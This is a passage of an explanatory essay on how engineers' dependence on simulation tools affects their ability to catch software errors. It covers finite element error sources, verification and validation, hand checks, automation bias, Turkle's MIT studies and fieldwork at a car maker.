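# How reliance on simulation tools changed engineers' ability to catch tool errors

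## How can a simulation be wrong, and how would an engineer notice?

Simulation tools are computer programs that predict how a physical thing will behave by solving equations for a model of it. Structural engineers use them to find the forces in a building frame, nuclear engineers to follow the course of a reactor accident, and makers of medical devices to study how fluid moves through a nozzle or pump. Engineers adopted these programs because they handle problems far too large to work out by hand. That also means a wrong answer can be hard to recognise, because nobody has the full right answer to compare it with. The concrete base of the Norwegian gas platform Sleipner A sank in 1991 after an analysis underestimated the forces in its walls. Engineers have long argued over whether dependence on software weakens the judgment needed to catch such errors, and people who check AI systems' work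 now face a similar question. The answer depends on what can go wrong in a simulation and how an engineer could notice it.

### What the program does

Finite element analysis is probably the most-used simulation technique in engineering, according to *How to get meaningful and correct results from your finite element model* (Bäker, 2018). The engineer starts with the geometry, a simplified shape of the part or building. The program divides that shape into a mesh of many small pieces, called elements, which meet at points called nodes. The engineer then enters the material, the loads, and the supports, which are where and how the structure is held. For example, the end of a beam may rest on a wall and turn freely, or a heavy connection may clamp it in place.

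For each element, the program calculates a stiffness, which is the force needed at the nodes to move them by a given amount. It combines these stiffnesses into one large set of equations, K u = f, where K is the stiffness of the whole structure, u is the unknown movements of the nodes and f is the loads. Some of the movements at the supports are zero, and the program solves for all the others together. It then calculates the strain from the differences in movement between neighbouring nodes, calculates the stress (force per unit of area) from the strain and material data, and displays the stresses as colours on the shape.

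Every step involves a choice, and the program applies a default if the engineer doesn't make one. Bäker advises against ever accepting the default element type without thought, because that choice is often the crucial one in the model. Many programs also take numbers without units, so an engineer who draws a part in millimetres and enters the material data in metres will still get a picture of the results despite the mismatch.

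### Five sources of faulty output

The program may contain a bug. Schwinger and Heller (2009), in *Understanding the Limitations of Structural Engineering Software*, describe programs that miscalculate how far the tip of a cantilever (a beam projecting beyond its support) will drop. The programs ignore the sag of the girder underneath, so the tip can drop much further than calculated. Software companies publish lists of such defects. Bentley's *STAAD.Pro 22.01.00.39* lists a high-severity error in the deflection check for all design codes. The data supplied with a program can also be wrong. CROSS (2026), a British scheme through which engineers confidentially report safety concerns, published a case in which a program's database contained the wrong properties for a steel section.

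Wrong input is a more ordinary source of error. *Modeling Errors and Accuracy*, a set of lecture notes from a finite element course at West Virginia University, gives forgetting a load as the standard example. Unit mistakes and unnoticed default settings are also input errors.

A coarse mesh produces a different kind of error. Each element can deform only in simple ways, so a mesh with too few elements, or elements of a poor type, often behaves more stiffly than the real object. Engineers can't reliably spot this problem by looking at the mesh. Bäker shows a simulation of a metal foam under compression with more than 700,000 elements. The mesh looks fine, but with the simplest elements the simulated foam was much too stiff.

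A model can also be unsuitable, meaning that the program correctly solves equations that describe something other than the thing to be built. CROSS published a case from a large private house, where a concrete slab had to carry a blockwork wall. The designers entered the wall as a sheet of concrete. When they moved the slab into a second program to work out its reinforcement, the wall became a line with the same stiffness, in effect a very stiff beam as deep as the wall was high. In the model, this imaginary beam helped to hold up the slab, so the builders cast the slab with about half the steel it needed. Nobody noticed the mistake until the wall cracked. The repair required temporary props and then a heavy steel beam under the wall.

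Finally, an engineer can misread a correct result. Finite element programs calculate stress at certain points inside each element, then extrapolate to draw a smooth coloured plot. In Bäker's example, the material of a metal lug yields at 180 megapascals, so the stress cannot go higher, but the plot shows a much higher peak. In such materials, the extrapolated stress can be double the true limit or more, and the plot can show maxima where none exist.

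Engineers look for these faults through verification, which checks that the program solved the equations correctly, and validation, which checks against the physical world that they were the right equations. *An Overview of the ASME Guide for Verification and Validation* (Schwer, 2006), which summarises guidance from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, splits verification into two tasks. One of these, code verification, looks for bugs. One method is to make up a solution, such as a curved shape for a beam, and use the beam equation to calculate the load that would produce exactly that shape. The tester then enters this load into the program and checks that it returns the original curve.

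Calculation verification estimates how much error the mesh contributes, usually by running the model again with smaller elements. Suppose the error shrinks with the square of the element size, so halving the element size cuts the error to a quarter. If a deflection of 9.0 mm becomes 9.6 mm on the finer mesh, the true solution of the equations lies near 9.8 mm. An engineer can do this in an afternoon for many models, yet Schwer calls the lack of such studies perhaps the largest omission in the verification of solid mechanics.

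Neither task would have saved the slab. A finer mesh would have brought the designers closer to the exact answer for a concrete wall that did not exist. NAFEMS, an international association for engineering simulation, notes that evidence of a well-refined mesh is not thorough validation. Proper validation needs experiments, and Schwer recommends that modellers finish their predictions before seeing the measurements, because people tend to tune a model to a known answer. Few building projects can afford such experiments, so on an ordinary job the nearest substitute is to compare the results with a simpler theory that tests and long use have supported.

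Wrong input doesn't fit neatly into either category. If an engineer means to enter 20 but types 2, the model no longer matches the engineer's own equations. That is a failure of verification, but neither a bug test nor a finer mesh would show it. If the engineer misread the drawing and meant to enter 2, only a comparison with something outside the model will reveal the mistake. Bäker uses "verification" more broadly than Schwer does, to include checking that the loads and supports are right.

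| Source of faulty output | Example | What can reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Program bug | Cantilever deflection leaves out the girder's sag | Code verification |
| Wrong input | A load left out | Verification in Bäker's wide sense, if the entry differs from what the engineer intended; otherwise a comparison with the drawings or the real structure |
| Coarse mesh | Foam model much too stiff | Calculation verification |
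| Unsuitable model | Blockwork wall entered as concrete | Validation |
| Misread result | Extrapolated peak taken for a real stress | Neither, since the calculated values are right; the engineer has to know what the plot displays |

Only the bug is clearly the developer's fault. Software companies sometimes classify errors differently. Ansys' *Definition of Errors in CFD Simulations*, written for programs that simulate fluid flow, lists "user errors" separately from numerical and modelling errors, though users can cause those too because they choose the mesh and the model. Schwer assigns coarse-mesh errors to the user, since a developer cannot vouch for a mesh that someone else will make.

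In a series of international exercises in the nuclear industry, several teams modelled the same experiment with the same program, and their results varied widely whichever program they used. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Good Practices for User Effect Reduction* (1998) cites an earlier review which concluded that users have a "dominant effect" on the predicted behaviour. The agency lists causes other than carelessness, including thin guidance, missing data about the test facility and the computer on which the program ran. *Benchmarking CO2 Storage Simulations* (2025), a more recent comparison of underground carbon dioxide storage models, found on small samples that set-up and numerical choices influenced the results, while the choice of simulator was not a leading factor.

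Engineers' confidence in their own skill is also a poor guide to whether their simulations are right. The US Food and Drug Administration compared 28 simulations of flow through a simple medical device with laboratory measurements. A later review, *Fluid–Structure Interaction Analyses of Biological Systems Using Smoothed-Particle Hydrodynamics*, reports that some self-described experts were far off while some self-described beginners came close.

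When a user makes a mistake, the simulation can present the results as tables and coloured plots in the same format as a correct answer, so the mistake is hard to recognise. A presentation to the European engineering network FENET (2001) warned that graphical interfaces make people feel that the model must be fine if the program gives no warning. Rauch (2014), in *The "Ins" and "Outs" of the Software Black Box*, recalls how often engineers answer a question about a design with "that's what the output said". Using a tool without knowing how it reaches its results is usually called black-boxing.

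### A check on one beam

A beam 8 m long rests on a support at each end and carries 20 kilonewtons (kN) on every metre, roughly the weight of two tonnes. The total load is 160 kN. The beam is not moving, so the two supports together must push up with 160 kN, and by symmetry each pushes with 80 kN. Each support therefore carries wL/2, where w is the load per metre and L is the length.

The bending moment, the turning effect that bends the beam, is largest in the middle. An engineer can calculate it by imagining a cut there and considering the left half. The support pushes up with 80 kN at 4 m from the cut, which produces a turning effect of 320 kN·m. The load on that half is also 80 kN and acts on average 2 m from the cut, which produces 160 kN·m in the opposite direction. The bending moment is the difference, 160 kN·m, which matches the general formula wL²/8.

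Now suppose a program reports 42 kN at each support. The two add up to 84 kN, so 76 kN of the load is missing. No choice of mesh or material could make that total correct for a beam on two supports. The engineer can't tell from the sum alone whether part of the load never entered the model, the model contains a support that the real beam lacks, or the program has a fault.

An engineer can see this without knowing finite element theory, but has to know that the forces on a resting object balance. The engineer also needs the intended load from the drawings, because a figure copied from the program's input screen would repeat any typing error. Programs report many combinations of loads, some with safety factors multiplied in, so the engineer has to know which one the 42 refers to. Someone also has to look at the support forces, even though the task was probably to size the beam.

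Some errors leave the forces in balance. Suppose the program gives the correct 80 kN at each support but a moment of only 53 kN·m in the middle. An engineer who remembers the standard result for a beam clamped at both ends, wL²/24 in the middle and wL²/12 at the ends, will recognise the 53 and suspect that somebody entered the supports as clamped. The largest moment in that model is 107 kN·m, so a beam sized to it would have two thirds of the strength it needs. Neither check would catch wrong data for the steel section, because the support forces and the moment in this beam do not depend on its stiffness. The deflection does, so comparing it with 5wL⁴/384EI (E describes the material and I the cross-section) would reveal the error.

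Hand checks do catch such errors in practice. In *The dangers of software and code changes*, an engineer posting as Eng16080 describes checking a timber beam by hand and noticing that the end reactions were off. The program's default had moved to a newer edition of the American loading code, and the software was counting only 70% of the snow load where the engineer expected all of it. We can't tell from one anonymous post how common such catches are. Checking is also not always welcome. CROSS describes a reporter who found that a force from another engineer's finite element model did not exist, and who then met reluctance to look at the calculations again.

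The beam sum is a hand calculation, meaning a short, approximate calculation done from basic principles without the tool. It is one of several strategies that engineers report using. Its value depends on its independence, which is how far its method and assumptions differ from those of the result being checked. If the drawing gives the wrong load, the program and the hand calculation will agree and both be wrong.

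### Four reasons a faulty output passes

Suppose an engineer signed off the 42 kN. The engineer may once have been able to do the sum but lost the skill through lack of use, which is called deskilling. A poor test score today would not be enough to show this, because a researcher also has to show that the engineer once had the skill. The best evidence would come from testing the same people without the tool, before and after a period of relying on it, and comparing them with similar people who kept practising.

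Another possible explanation is that the engineer never learned to judge results, because a program did the work that used to teach this skill. Rauch learned design by repetition and came to know what a result should be before calculating it, and he asks when engineers who start on software will develop that feel. CROSS's *Further example of incorrect finite element modelling*, a follow-up to the slab case, gives this concern some support. A reporter found masonry walls rigidly attached to concrete slabs in another building model, and the scheme's commentators suspected that many engineers' education leaves masonry out. Testing this explanation means comparing people at the same career stage who trained with and without the tool. Comparing today's juniors with today's seniors would not isolate the effect of training, because the seniors also have more experience.

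A third possibility is that the engineer was still able to do the sum but did not. Psychologists distinguish two forms of this. Automation complacency is checking an automated system too little because it is usually right, as when the engineer never opens the table of support forces. Automation bias is accepting a system's answer despite available evidence against it, as when the engineer sees that the forces add up to 84 but assumes the program is right anyway. Angelina Stasulis, a structural engineer writing in STRUCTURE magazine, thinks the apparent power of modelling software can lull even the most experienced engineers into complacency. That is a practitioner's impression, but an experiment can test it. Researchers can plant known mistakes, called seeded errors, in the work and record the detection rate, the share that checkers notice. If the rate jumps when researchers warn the same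 people that something is wrong, the checkers had the skill but were not looking. A log of which results each checker opened would help distinguish complacency from bias.

Finally, the engineer may have had no way to check, because the deadline was that evening, the checker received the drawings without the model, or no simpler case existed for comparison. Schwer notes that users typically cannot see a program's source code, and Rauch notes that manuals often say little about the process inside. If checkers catch more errors when given more time, the model file or a reference result, but no training, that would suggest this explanation is right. Engineers can treat a program as a black box because they lack this access or because they never learned the method, so the behavior alone does not show which cause applies.

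One reason can also lead to another. An engineer who stops checking because the program is always right may be unable to do the check ten years later. A single test at that point would show only that the engineer can't do it.

The house slab case shows that an incident report may settle little. *What we're learning from CROSS* (Livesey, 2025) lists the missing safeguards: a check of the modelling concept or the results, a basic hand calculation, an independent review of the model, and experienced oversight of the final drawings. It adds that the designers modelled the wall as concrete to save time, which suggests they were under pressure. But the published accounts leave out whether anyone in that office could have sized the slab by hand or had ever done so, how many hours the job allowed, and what a checker would have received.

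## What did engineers and scientists say they lost when they moved into simulation?

The published accounts of the cracked house slab leave out whether the designers could ever have sized it by hand. People who went from working by hand to using software can describe what they stopped doing. Sherry Turkle, a sociologist and psychologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), collected such accounts twice, about twenty years apart. Many of the people she met worried that software made errors harder to see. Others, often in the same departments, thought it had taught them things that hand calculation never did.

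The first study concerned Project Athena, which MIT began in 1983 to bring networked computers and teaching software into undergraduate courses. In 1986 a faculty committee commissioned a study of its effects from Turkle and Donald Schon, who was known for his work on how professionals think. *Project Athena at MIT* (Turkle and Schon, 1988) covers four departments: architecture and planning, civil engineering, chemistry, and physics. Their team mainly conducted interviews, but also observed some classes and laboratories. In each department they found what they called a "sacred space", a part of the work that professors wanted to keep computers out of. For some civil engineers it was structural analysis, because they feared that software might blind engineers to important sources of error and uncertainty. Across the departments, professors with such worries routinely used computers in their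 own research and saw no contradiction.

### Civil engineering students and GROWLTIGER

By 1970, a finite element program called STRUDL had reached the classrooms of MIT's civil engineering department. Wim Overmeer did the fieldwork in the department and wrote the chapter on it with Schon. He interviewed thirty people between November 1986 and April 1987, including eleven undergraduates, all from the division that taught structures.

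John Slater, an assistant professor who also wrote software, made one of the sharpest complaints about STRUDL. He had been a student at MIT in the STRUDL years, and he said that students had fed every problem into the same procedure and then "pulled the lever". They could do the linear algebra, but few of them knew how to detail a beam. Older students had learned slower methods. In one, the engineer imagines the whole structure held still, releases one part at a time and follows the effect on the rest. In another, the engineer sketches roughly how the loaded structure will bend and works out the forces from the sketch. These methods were less accurate and prone to slips, but an engineer who has already sketched the bent shape can compare it with the program's picture. Slater was describing students who had never acquired a skill, and he had no test results to support his complaint. He also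 had a program of his own to promote.

That program, GROWLTIGER, lets a student draw a frame or truss on the screen, choose the dimensions, steel and loads, and see the forces and the bent shape. Changing a member and running the analysis again takes seconds. The students' reactions were overwhelmingly positive, and many said they had gained a feel for how structures behave. A student called Samuel (the researchers changed the students' names) had learned in class that stiffening one member affects its neighbours. He said he had not known such things to be "actual and true" until he saw them happen in his own building. Seven students described results that surprised them and made them work out why.

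The most detailed of these stories comes from a student called William. He removed a column from a complicated frame, and the forces in the rest of the frame went down. He didn't believe it, so he put the column back and reduced its stiffness in small steps until the trend convinced him. He concluded that the frame was almost balanced without the column, which had been adding bending to the columns in the middle. His approximate hand analysis also disagreed with the program. When he checked it, he found that it ignored how bending members pass forces to one another, and after that his results matched. Then he tried different loads and found that the frame would collapse without the column he had planned to leave out.

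A careful checker behaves much like this, and William could do it because each trial took so little effort. But only the hand analysis was an independent check. The runs with progressively weaker columns all came from the same program, so any bug in it could have affected them all. William also reworked his hand analysis after seeing the program's answer, so he ran the risk Schwer described of tuning a calculation to a known result. In this case the hand method was wrong, and a student who trusted it without question would have rejected a correct output.

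Eduardo Kausel, who taught the course on steel structures and worked as a consultant, was more worried. He had seen managers give complex programs to young engineers, who used them without judgment and sometimes without examining what the programs could do. He said the results "really are garbage". These engineers may never have learned to judge a result, or their managers may not have given them the guidance or time to do the job properly.

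Kausel first had students write their own programs so that they would not use other people's naively, but they spent far more time debugging than doing engineering. He then used the program GROWLTIGER alongside hand methods. Students found that the program and the frame theory they had learned gave very different answers. They had carefully chosen each member's moment of inertia, which governs how much it bends, but had entered more or less arbitrary cross-sectional areas that were too small. The areas affected the program's results because it accounted for the slight stretching and shortening of the members, which hand methods for frames usually ignore. Kausel thought the episode taught the students to be more careful, and he knew about it only because he was following their projects closely.

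Kausel let students check their homework with GROWLTIGER, but they found it too much trouble. One said it didn't matter that much whether the answer was right. The teaching assistant remarked that, with so much other work, nobody was going to walk from a dormitory to the computer room just to check. She also pointed out that engineers in industry have to do the reverse and check the computer's results with hand calculations. The students had the skill and the tool but lacked the inclination, which is the third of the four reasons why a faulty output passes. Their reluctance had little to do with trust in a machine, since the work they left unchecked was their own.

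Another program, MACAVITY, was meant to teach students to write the equations that balance the forces on a simple beam, which can also reveal a missing load. Two of the students interviewed remembered using it. They had discovered that typing certain words made the program solve the problem, so they stopped writing the equations. They also found the exercises far too easy, which suggests they already knew the method, but a beginner who used the same shortcut might never learn it.

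A few students had doubts about GROWLTIGER too. They thought it could hide what was going on in the analysis, and one said that a student probably learns more by doing a small problem by hand. Nobody had tested which students were right. The developers were planning a trial at Texas A&M University, which had hundreds of students and too few computers for all of them, so those without access could serve as a control group. Overmeer and Schon doubted that such a trial would capture important parts of the students' experience. But without a comparison of that kind, the interviews can't establish whether GROWLTIGER's users would have caught more or fewer faulty outputs than students who calculated by hand, or whether students who said they had a feel for structures were right.

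### Laboratories and building sites

Dagmar Ringe, who ran the undergraduate chemistry laboratory, had seen the problem before Athena began. She had installed a few small computers to do the students' calculations, and found that many students typed in their numbers and got back a result without any idea whether it was reasonable. They did not even know whether their data should form a straight line or a curve. This is black-boxing, and it points to the second reason, which is that students never learn a skill because the program does the work. Ringe had the programs changed so that students had to specify the steps of the analysis themselves. She didn't report whether they then became better at recognising an unreasonable number.

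The physicists at MIT were among the most suspicious of computers, but their laboratories produced some of the best evidence in favour of them. Martin Deutsch, a senior physicist, thought a black box was the most dangerous thing in a laboratory, so when he wrote the software for the department's Junior Laboratory, he tried to let students see how it worked. In one experiment, students used electric and magnetic fields to measure a property of the electron. Deutsch said that before the computer arrived, they had very little feeling for what an error in a measurement meant. His program accepted a data point only if the student also entered its uncertainty, and students could remove this requirement only by altering the program. By Deutsch's account, working by hand had not given students the sense of error that critics feared computers would take away.

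Computers also helped by cutting the time for some experiments by a factor of five or six. Previously, a student whose only run gave strange data couldn't connect it with the theory and had to use clean data that somebody else had prepared. With a computer, the student could repeat the experiment many times and see how real measurements scatter around the theory's predictions. Turkle and Schon call this result paradoxical, because several physicists had expected computers to draw students away from the physical world. One student, however, said that working by hand yielded only about a quarter as many data points but forced him to think about each one.

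Robert Ledoux, who taught a first-year seminar on computers in physics, noticed that when an apparatus failed, students first suspected the computer. The cause was usually mundane, such as a loose wire or a switch that nobody had turned on. The students' suspicion is the opposite of automation bias, but they knew something was wrong because the apparatus had stopped working. Engineers get no such warning when a faulty output looks plausible.

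The physics results may also not apply to structural engineering, because the computer in the Junior Laboratory recorded and processed measurements of real electrons and atoms. A simulation tool predicts what something will do, often before it exists, so the user has no measurements to compare with the result. Deutsch drew the same distinction, welcoming computers that handled data but objecting to simulations because he feared that people would expect something to happen in the world after seeing it happen in a model.

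An architecture student made a similar error when he used a computer to draw a road up a slope too steep to build on without moving a great deal of earth. When Professor Gary Hack asked him to explain, he replied that the road crossed only one contour line. On that screen, one contour represented 25 feet of height, because the student could not tell the lines apart if he drew them any closer together. Hack caught the error because he knew the site well. He thought that drawing contours by hand fixes a site in the designer's memory, which would make this another skill the student had not acquired. The fourth reason, having no good way to check, explains the error at least as well, since the small screen could not show the slope in detail.

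### Checking drawings and proteins in the 2000s

By the time of Turkle's second round of research, designers and scientists no longer had much choice about using simulation. She visited their workplaces and brought some of them together at MIT workshops in 2003 and 2005. *Simulation and Its Discontents* (Turkle, 2009) describes gains and losses, but her own essay concentrates on the losses. She explains in the opening chapter, *What Does Simulation Want?*, that she focused on people's discontents because they draw attention to what simulation leaves out.

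That is a sensible way to discover how checking can fail, but it reveals little about how often it does. Physics World's *The value of simulation* (2010), a critical review of the book, makes a similar complaint. The reviewer wanted Turkle to quantify opinions in both periods and show how they had changed. Without that, readers can't tell whether a remark reflects a widespread problem or one unhappy designer. The review also notes that the book's second half, four case studies by other authors, is largely positive. Some of the 1980s material, including the student with the 25-foot contour, reappears in the book, so the two studies are not entirely separate evidence.

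A few of the cases are specific enough to show which check failed. Howard Ramsen, an architect in his mid-fifties, had trained in the 1970s and learned computer-aided design in the early 1990s to stay competitive. He checked all the dimensions when he drew a building by hand, but not when he used a computer, because it seemed presumptuous to check a machine that worked to hundredths of an inch. On one large project he made an input error, didn't check the drawings, and learned of the mistake only after the contractor had poured the foundation and started on the framing. The contractor admitted that he used to check hand-drawn plans all the time but had poured this foundation from the computer drawing without checking it.

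Of Turkle's cases, this one most clearly supports the third reason, specifically automation complacency. Ramsen had not lost the skill of checking dimensions, since he had done it for years and later went back to designing by hand. He never looked for a warning, whereas in a case of automation bias he would have dismissed one. He took the precision of the drawings as a sign that they were correct. The contractor's check should have caught what Ramsen missed, but it relied on the same assumption. The evidence is limited, because this is one remembered incident and it involves drawing software, which records dimensions and doesn't predict how a building will behave. Still, each man was comparing how he treated hand drawings with how he treated computer drawings, which is the closest the book comes to a comparison group.

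Turkle also describes how software removed a clue people had used to judge how far to trust a result. Diane Griffin, who ran a laboratory that worked out the structures of proteins, explained that a polished drawing of a protein used to take so long that nobody made one until the structure was settled. Colleagues could therefore tell from a rough drawing that the scientist was still unsure. A program can now produce the polished version in two seconds. When Griffin showed such pictures and warned that the errors were large, her audience still took the structure as finished, so she began to make ugly figures on purpose. Architects reported the same problem with drawings that looked complete while the engineers were still working on the geometry. Reviewers who used to look harder at rough work no longer know where to look. This loss is closest to the fourth reason, because the drawings have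 become less informative even if the reviewers' skill is intact.

Griffin's best-known story is about an error she did catch. She was working with a biologist who had a background in engineering and computer science. His group wrote a simulation to find a protein's lowest-energy shape, and they were proud of the structure it produced. Griffin saw that no working protein could look like that. At most, she said, it resembled a protein that a cell was breaking down. She brought the group books and showed them an alpha helix, a common coil in protein chains. They rejected her objection because the program had calculated that their structure had the lowest energy, and she eventually gave up.

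A program of this kind searches for the lowest value of its own energy formula. It can do so perfectly and still return an impossible molecule if the formula or its settings are wrong, so the group's program could have passed every verification test and failed validation. As Griffin tells it, this is automation bias, since the group had contrary evidence and preferred the output. But her colleagues may not have known enough about proteins to understand why the objection was decisive. They would then have lacked a skill because they had trained in a different field, not because a tool had taken it away. Turkle gives only Griffin's side of the argument, not the engineers'.

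Griffin banned software that fitted protein structures automatically in her laboratory. When a student used it for part of a model, she made the student rebuild that part by hand, and it turned out that the program had got the structure wrong. Programs that predict protein structures have become far more accurate since then, so this example is weak evidence of how reliable they are today. Her other worry, that students didn't check their converted data, is more relevant now. As a graduate student, Griffin had written her own code to convert data between formats, and writing programs that failed had taught her to check the output. Her students clicked on a window, and when something went wrong they did not open the converted file to see whether it was full of zeros. A file of zeros is easy to spot, so the students probably lacked the habit of looking more than the ability to understand what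 they saw.

At the 2003 workshop, a molecular biologist gave a smaller example of a weak check. He said his students could not tell x¹² from x²⁴, but they did know to press the calculator button twice to make sure of the answer. Repeating the calculation may reveal a mistyped digit but not a wrong formula, for the same reason that William's repeated runs could not reveal a bug in GROWLTIGER.

### Weapons designers without tests

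Nuclear weapons designers lost their most important check when the United States banned nuclear testing in 1992. Until then, designers at the Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore laboratories could explode a device under the Nevada desert and compare the result with their predictions. Designers who joined later had seen explosions only on screens and in virtual reality rooms. Adam Luft, a senior designer at Los Alamos, said designers can still manage verification, although there are too many equations to check individually, but validation is the hard part.

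The designers still have some evidence to check simulations against. Luft can simulate a device that the laboratory tested before the ban, compare the result with the recorded one, and use the difference to judge how other simulations may be wrong. He also runs extra simulations to find out whether a program is behaving reasonably. He thinks all of the simulations are wrong to some degree, and that the skill lies in knowing how. The old tests presumably help less the more a design differs from the devices that were tested. The designers' situation is the clearest case of the fourth reason in either study, because no amount of skill or diligence would give them a new test result. Turkle's account establishes that they lost a safeguard, but she does not report a faulty output that got past them and leaves open whether any did as a result.

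Luft and some of his colleagues also distrusted code they had not written. He was wary of changing a weapon without writing the code himself. One colleague said that the older designers had all written a program from scratch, while the younger ones modified somebody else's without understanding every part. If so, the younger designers had missed a stage of training. But this is how senior people judged their juniors, who also had less experience, and nobody tested either group. Knowing the code helps a designer find bugs, but it can't replace the missing test explosions, because a designer may understand every line of a program whose equations do not match the real device.

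In the research of the 2000s, Turkle found that attitudes to simulation did not divide neatly by age. Law & Liberty's *Revaluing the Real*, another review of the book, says that the objections of the 1980s had generally come from older professors. At Livermore, older scientists who had been very hostile to simulation became much more positive after the laboratory began to compare weapons design with building bridges, which engineers do not test before they build them. The comparison is generous, since bridge designers can draw on long experience of earlier bridges' successes and failures. At Los Alamos, a younger designer was surprised at how little the virtual reality room added to ordinary plots on a computer screen. Some older scientists in other fields defended software whose workings they could not see. They argued that even people who read a program's code no longer read the layers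 of machine instructions underneath it.

Physics World defends black boxes on broader grounds, arguing that scientists can't understand the inner workings of every tool they use and often need only the principles. The scientific community still has the knowledge that one person has lost, and people who don't have to relearn it have time for new work. This argument is strong for a published method that many people understand and use, but weaker where the community is small and works in secret. At the 2005 workshop, weapons scientists talked about a senior designer at Livermore who was about to retire. He knew the older programs on which the current ones depended, and his memory was so good that he had never written down much of what mattered. His colleagues started videotaping him and the other scientists who were about to leave.

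## Why do some workplaces keep checking their software while others stop?

Turkle relied mostly on what engineers and scientists told her about their habits. Other researchers have spent months or years watching people use their software at work. They found large differences between occupations, and even between groups in the same company. People kept questioning their tools where the people who built a model also had to interpret its results, and where they could compare the model with something outside the software. None of these researchers planted errors, so their studies show who checked and how, but not what share of faulty outputs the checkers caught.

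### A car maker that hoped to stop crashing cars

Bailey, Leonardi and Barley (2012), in *The Lure of the Virtual*, describe a large American car maker under the pseudonym IAC. Between July 2003 and July 2006, their team watched the company's engineers at work on 163 occasions. They followed 34 people in Michigan, who designed parts, ran physical tests or ran simulations, and 11 simulation engineers at a new centre in Bangalore, India.

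"The Lure of the Virtual" distinguishes three ways of using a representation, which is anything that stands for something else. People work with or on a representation when they read an email or edit a drawing. They work through one when changing it changes the real thing, as when an operator in a control room adjusts a paper mill's machines. They work within one when it temporarily replaces the real thing, as when an engineer crashes a simulated truck. An operator who gives a wrong command may spoil the paper, and somebody will probably notice. Nothing happens to the real truck when its simulation is wrong, so the mistake can go unnoticed until someone compares the simulation with the truck.

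IAC's first crash models were too crude to mislead engineers. From the mid-1960s, its researchers represented a vehicle as a few blocks joined by springs, and the company didn't use these models to design vehicles. Finite element models became detailed enough to be useful in the mid-1990s, when faster computers could handle finer meshes. By the early 2000s, a simulated crash looked much like a film of a real one. The director of engineering said the company ultimately wanted simulations to replace physical tests, which were slow and expensive.

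In one meeting, an engineer showed that moving the engine mounts by 12 millimetres stopped them from breaking loose in a simulated crash. He warned that his team had trouble modelling the mounts and said the welds needed physical tests. The manager twice asked for confirmation that the simulation looked good, and the published exchange ends with the manager asking whether they really needed the test. The manager leaned towards accepting the output despite hearing a specific reason to doubt it, which is close to automation bias. But a test also cost money, which the company was trying to save.

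Bailey and colleagues think the realistic images led managers to trust the simulations too much. That can't be the whole explanation, because the simulation engineers saw the same images every day and trusted them less than the managers did. The models had also become more accurate, so some of the extra trust was justified. The engineers regularly found that their own models were wrong, an experience the managers largely lacked.

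One engineer spent hours on a simulated pickup crash in which the airbag hit the passenger dummy harder than it had in the physical test. On the screen, the truck looked identical to the real one. He went to the proving grounds, sat in the crashed truck and found a black smudge on the airbag and a similar residue inside the plastic flap that had covered it. He then played a video of the real crash beside the simulation and saw the flap flip up over a grab bar on the dashboard, which kept the airbag clear of the bar. He had left the flap out of his model, so the simulated airbag caught under the bar and opened 30 milliseconds late.

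The engineer discovered that the flap was missing from the model because the company had already crashed a real truck and let him climb into the wreck. A finer mesh would not have revealed the error. Bailey and colleagues say the truck would have received a lower government safety rating if he had not found it. That seems doubtful, since the agency rates vehicles by crashing real ones. The greater risk was probably a needless redesign.

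Managers then decided to send simulation work to Bangalore, where labour was cheaper. The Michigan engineers objected but lost the argument, so they divided their job into nine steps. They sent away the first three, which were building the mesh, setting the conditions and running the simulation, and kept the interpretation and the comparison with physical tests. Building a mesh seemed abstract enough to do without seeing a car.

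The Michigan engineers had underestimated how much they relied on their knowledge of cars. Designers often changed a part without telling the people responsible for neighbouring parts, so when an engineer assembled the model, some parts jutted through others. The Michigan engineers corrected only the overlaps that would affect the crash they were simulating, and they knew which ones mattered from looking at wrecks. The Bangalore centre had no wrecks and no test track, and most of its engineers had never driven. Two of them debated whether an overlap near the windscreen mattered for a certain frontal crash, couldn't decide, and fixed it just in case. Other overlaps stayed in the models and later disrupted the analysis. One engineer built half of a truck's fuel system and mirrored it to save time, which gave the truck a fuel door on each side.

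Bailey and colleagues' observations suggest that the Indian engineers had doubts but no good way to resolve them, though the researchers conclude that the engineers, like the managers, had too much faith in their models. The engineers knew that they lacked experience with cars, visited dealers to look at the undersides of vehicles, and constantly questioned the few colleagues who owned a car. They had to send questions for the designers through an analyst in Michigan. In *Transformational Technologies & the Creation of New Work Practices*, a related study of offshored engineering, Leonardi and Bailey (2008) found that Indian engineers preferred to learn from the engineers who sent the work, not from the coordinators who stood in for them on site.

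The company eventually gave the Bangalore engineers a room where they could take vehicles apart, and joined other car makers in building a proving ground in India. The main failure in Bangalore had been in building models, not in checking them. The company had kept the comparison with physical tests in Michigan, and someone was evidently still finding faults, because the company knew the problems were not declining.

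### Structural engineers who kept the gaps

Structural engineers can't crash-test a building, but they have been slower than some other engineers to let software run from the start of a job to the end. In *Technology Choices*, Bailey and Leonardi (2015) compare them with automotive engineers and with hardware engineers, who design electronic components such as chips. After a decade of fieldwork, Bailey and Leonardi argue that an occupation's circumstances strongly shape which tools its members adopt, more than personal taste or the technology itself does.

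*Minding the Gaps* (2010), which Bailey and Leonardi wrote with Jan Chong, examines one such choice. A technology gap is the point in a job where one program's output must become another's input. Hardware engineers wrote software that carried the data across automatically. Structural engineers left the gaps open, although crossing them took considerable time and effort. Their managers wanted to manage the work and the workers in a way that suited the occupation and the industry's constraints, rather than use the technology as efficiently as possible.

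Structural engineers have several reasons to keep checking their software. A licensed engineer who signs a design can be personally liable for it, so signing numbers that nobody in the office can explain is risky. Chip designers can test a prototype before selling a million copies, but most buildings are one of a kind, and engineers can't load them to failure first. Chips also changed so fast, and grew to contain so many parts, that designers could no longer work by hand. The formula for the bending moment in a beam has not changed, so a senior engineer can still use it to check a junior's work. A junior who has to transfer forces from one program to the next also has a reason to look at them.

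But a gap between programs can cause errors as well as reveal them. The designers of the cracked house slab made their mistake while moving their model from one program to another. Re-entering numbers by hand also gives an engineer another chance to mistype one. To find out whether the gaps help on balance, a researcher would have to compare the number of errors engineers catch there with the number they introduce.

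Juniors can also learn outside the gaps. *Teaching-Learning Ecologies* (2011) reports observations of structural engineers in three firms and hardware engineers in three others, and finds that the two occupations differed in how people learned and who took part. Barner, Brown and Gestson (2019) describe one episode of learning in detail in *Conceptual Representations in the Workplace and Classroom Settings*. One researcher worked for three months as a part-time intern at a firm in the Pacific Northwest with more than 20 structural engineers. Two engineers there were designing a roof next to a taller building and wanted to know how much snow could blow over the taller building's parapet and pile up below. The American loading standard had no method for that case, so they asked a senior colleague.

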